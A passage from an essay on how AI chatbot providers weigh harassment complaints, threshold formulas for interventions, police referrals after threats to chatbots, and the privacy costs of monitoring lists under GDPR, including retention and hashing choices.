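The second illustration started from 30% because Keller's complaint was credible. But a harasser may also have good reason to complain. If Keller is the one harassing the user, a complaint could make the user lose the account where she keeps her evidence.

A false complaint of this kind may be hard to expose because most of it can be true. Keller could write that a former colleague is compiling a file on him, that she has his photograph and his working hours, and that he is frightened. The provider would open her account and find the file, with those details in it. A reviewer might take this as confirmation of the complaint, although the file's existence doesn't establish whether she or Keller is the harasser.

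Jane Doe's complaint was different because it described things that an innocent user would have had little reason to produce, such as the psychological reports about her. A provider that receives a complaint should look for details like these that fit one explanation much better than the other. A dated refusal or a court order would qualify, although the provider should check whom the order protects, since both people may have applied for one.

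The number of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems. Five messages from Keller and his friends may all rest on one person's account of events, so a provider that counted them as five independent pieces of evidence would repeat the mistake of the second illustration.

The provider also needs to be careful in how it replies to a complaint. If it told Keller that it had examined the account and found a draft court statement, it would be telling a harasser what his victim was planning. Even confirming that she has an account could help him. This caution hurts real victims like Doe, because a provider that protects the accused user's privacy can tell them very little. It could at least tell every complainant that someone has read the complaint, how to send more evidence, and how to get help from the police or a court.

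### Illustration 3: what a mistake would cost

How sure a provider must be depends on what it plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that the user is a harasser, *C* the cost of wrongly acting against an innocent user, and *H* the harm that the action would avert if the user really is a harasser. Acting has an expected benefit of *p* × *H* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The benefit is larger when

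*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of *C* to *H* matters. Suppose a question about the user's purpose places a burden of 1 unit on an innocent user, and stopping a harasser prevents 200 units of harm. The burdens assigned to the other responses in the table are also invented. The last column assumes a response prevents only a tenth as much harm.

| Response | Cost of a mistake | Probability needed if *H* is 200 | Probability needed if *H* is 20 |
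|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the purpose | 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Withhold one answer | 5 | 2.4% | 20% |
| Suspend the account | 50 | 20% | 71% |
| Refer the user to the police | 200 | 50% | 91% |

When *H* is 200, a flag from the first illustration is right slightly too rarely, 0.45% of the time, to justify even a question. Questioning every flagged user would do about 147,000 units of harm to innocent users in total and prevent at most 658 × 200, or 131,600. A flag from the second illustration, which is right 1.3% of the time, would justify a question but not withholding an answer.

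The column for 200 overstates the case for some of these responses, though. Asking a question stops only a harasser who gives himself away or loses his nerve, and most could invent a court case. Withholding Keller's working hours prevents little harm if the user can find them elsewhere. A suspended user can still go to Keller's office. *H* has to be the harm that the particular response would prevent, which is usually much less than all the harm the harasser might do.

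The formula has a more serious problem at 37%, the probability after Keller's complaint and all twelve requests. If a suspension averted 200, then under the formula the provider should suspend the account, although the user is probably innocent. Applied to a hundred such cases, this rule would suspend the accounts of about 63 innocent people, nearly all of whom were gathering evidence against someone else. The total harm might still be lower, but a woman who lost her court file this way could reasonably object that all the company's evidence against her applied equally to a victim. For severe responses, the formula is therefore better used as a minimum requirement. The provider should not impose a suspension that fails the test, and even when one passes, it still needs evidence that separates this user from innocent people whose activity looks the same.

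A provider can also reduce the harm its mistakes do. Suppose it let suspended users download their files and decided appeals within a few days, so that the harm of a wrongful suspension fell from 50 to 10. With *H* at 200, the probability needed to justify a suspension would fall from 20% to just under 5%. But the download would also give a harasser his dossier, so it would be safer to let users recover only what they wrote or uploaded themselves, not what the system found for them.

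OpenAI varies its response to possible violence according to the risk. Its reviewers can dismiss a flag as low risk, close the account, or refer the case for a deeper investigation. These investigations use structured criteria and are reserved for a small number of cases. The company keeps its criteria for calling the police flexible because a user may not state the target, means and timing of an attack. This makes it easier to catch someone who reveals little, but also increases the risk of mistakes.

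### Police at the door

Two recent cases show why a police referral belongs at the bottom of that table. On 24 November 2026 a South Korean man in his forties, annoyed by an answer from Claude, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic immediately gave the message and his details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help, according to 김 (2026), *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*. The police traced him through his internet address and went to his flat on 2 December, with a special operations unit standing by. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that police told AFP they wanted to check whether he had explosives or other hazardous materials. They found no explosives. He said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke. The police judged him harmless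 and closed the case on the spot.

An elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg in April 2026. According to Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, he had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, and the FBI had alerted the French authorities. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking an AI questions.

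Neither referral was necessarily unreasonable, since both men had written about killing or bombing and nobody could know that they would not try. But if even referrals based on explicit statements can lead to armed police at the home of someone who poses no danger, that would probably happen much more often with referrals based on twelve ordinary requests.

Public pressure mostly favours more referrals. Herald Economy's *AI한테만 말했는데”…챗봇과 은밀한 대화, 민·형사 재판 증거로 쓰인다* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the Washington Post, reports that OpenAI promised to refer worrying conversations more actively after it had failed to report the suspects in the shootings at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University. Referrals have also had clear successes, as in Brazil, where police arrested a man who had apparently tried to hire someone to kill him and his son, after OpenAI passed on his conversation. But Herald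 Economy worries that people could face punishment for a moment of anger or an extreme remark they never meant to act on.

Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The criteria, numbers and error rates of such referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You? Part 2* (Christakis, 2026), a legal study of how chatbot conversations leave their users' control. OpenAI's quarterly total does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous. A provider could publish how many referrals led to charges and how many the police closed without action. Those figures would be imperfect, because police can prevent a crime without charging anyone, but they would give some idea of the error rate.

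### A second file on Keller

A monitor can detect that twelve requests are about Keller only if it records that they are. Its list for this user would itself be a dossier on Keller, with his employer, county, car and probable working hours, and the provider would hold that list whichever explanation of the log was true. Keller never agreed to this and may not use the system. The list would also reveal that the user is in a dispute with Keller and may be afraid of him.

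The mosaic effect applies to the provider's records too. The provider already stores the conversations, but facts about Keller scattered over nine of them are hard to find. With a list organised by name, someone could find them in seconds.

Christakis describes four ways stored conversations can reach other people: a company refers them to the police, a government demands them, a party to a lawsuit obtains them, or someone steals them. A list of who has asked about whom would make each more damaging.

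The lawsuit is the most awkward for the applicant. Christakis reports that in December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, most of them from people with no part in it. People can also face demands for their conversations in their own divorces and other disputes. The applicant might have asked a chatbot where she would be safest, or admitted to it that she once answered one of Keller's messages kindly, and Keller's lawyer would want to read both. The Washington Post analysis found chatbot records used as evidence in at least 12 lawsuits over two years. Herald Economy says the real number is probably higher, because parties don't have to file everything they obtain.

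So far, governments have obtained the contents of few OpenAI accounts, although the company has hundreds of millions of users. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for conversation content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It also disclosed other data, such as account details, for 307 accounts, and granted one of ten emergency requests.

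But police could also demand a list organised by target to identify everyone who had asked about a particular person. They already use "keyword" warrants to try to identify everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine. EFF, an American digital rights group, objects to these warrants and gives the example of a search for a well-known politician's name. Christakis expects similar demands for everyone who entered a particular prompt. A provider that already grouped requests by target could comply very easily. The police might be looking for a murdered woman's stalker, which would be a good use of the list, or for someone who had asked awkward questions about a minister.

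EFF also fears that people who don't trust the privacy of their chats will stop asking for help, for example with escaping an abusive relationship. It wants companies to fight bulk demands for user data in court, warn users before complying with a legal demand, and publish how many demands they receive. These measures all concern access by governments and others outside the company, so a provider could follow them and still search its own records for harassers. EFF's call for laws that minimise the personal data AI companies collect, use, keep and disclose is more relevant here, because a monitor that links requests over time has to keep more data.

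### What data-protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not ban monitoring for misuse, but it lets a company keep only the personal data it needs for a definite purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. These limits protect Keller as well as the user. A provider would have trouble justifying a permanent list of everyone its users had asked about, when almost none of those people were in danger.

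Two other GDPR rules are hard to apply here. A company that obtains data about people from somebody else normally has to tell them, and people can generally ask for a copy of what it holds about them. Either rule could lead Keller to discover the campaign if he is the victim, or to learn that someone is preparing a case if he is the harasser. The GDPR has exceptions for disclosures that would defeat the purpose of holding the data or harm another person's rights, but the provider can't apply them properly without knowing whether Keller is the victim or the harasser.

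The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. A suspension might count as one, so there may be a legal as well as a practical reason to have a person review it. But each review exposes the conversations to another reader, who may not work for the provider. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Christakis found that companies still poorly disclose their use of outside firms for tasks such as safety auditing, although the GDPR regulates such outsourcing. Users typically can't tell who may read what they wrote.

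### Short retention, hashed names and review after notice

A provider could answer the privacy objection by keeping less data, most simply by deleting it sooner. If it deletes records after 30 days, they cannot leak after that, and it will not still hold details of a user's old dispute years later.

But campaigns can last much longer than that. More than four months passed between the first reports about Jane Doe and the message that her lawyers call a death threat. Short retention also destroys evidence in the user's favour, including any message in which Keller admits what he has done. Anthropic may keep the scores for a flagged chat years longer than the text, so a suspicion could remain on record after the conversation that would have explained it is deleted. A provider should delete the score no later than the text. Even then it can't promise to delete everything on time, because, as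 Christakis points out, a government can ask a company to preserve data that the user believes are deleted.

A provider could also hash the names. Hashing turns a name into a random-looking string that is always the same for that name, so a monitor could count requests about Keller without storing his name in readable form. This would hide his name from a thief who only read the list, but anyone who could hash "Robin Keller" could look for a match, including the provider, acting on its own or under a court order. For the same reason, European law would generally still treat the hashed list as personal data. Hashing also works poorly on real conversations, because "Robin", "R. Keller" and "my ex" all produce different strings, while two strangers with the same name produce the same one. A county, a car and an employer may also identify Keller without a name.

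Adding a different secret value for each account before hashing would help more. Keller's name would then produce a different string in each account. The monitor could still link one user's requests about Keller, but nobody could look up everyone who had asked about him without working through the accounts one by one. The provider could no longer notice several people acting together against one target, which seems an acceptable loss.

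The most protective choice is to keep no list and review an account only after a complaint. If a provider received 1,000 credible complaints and 30% were justified, its staff would open 1,000 accounts, of which up to 300 would belong to harassers. In the first illustration, they would have to open about 147,600 accounts to find 658 that belonged to harassers. The reviewer could also search only for material about the person who complained.

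This depends on someone complaining, and a target who receives unwanted letters may not know that an AI system helped write them, or which company runs it. By the time she finds out, the user may have deleted the chats. Staff would also read the private conversations of people named in complaints, so a harasser could have a stranger go through his victim's account by complaining about her. That would be unpleasant for her, though much less harmful than an automatic suspension, and a careful reviewer who read both sides' messages might clear her.

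Some providers may soon be unable to review any conversations. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read a user's conversation with Meta AI, because the processing happens inside hardware the company cannot see into. This makes the conversation much harder for the police, a litigant or a thief to obtain, which would reassure the woman preparing her case, but it also prevents Meta from reviewing the conversation when a target asks for help. Christakis recognises that a provider which cannot see a conversation cannot intervene to prevent harm. Meta could still train the model to refuse a request for Keller's working hours, but if Keller complained, nobody at the company could check who had told whom to stop.
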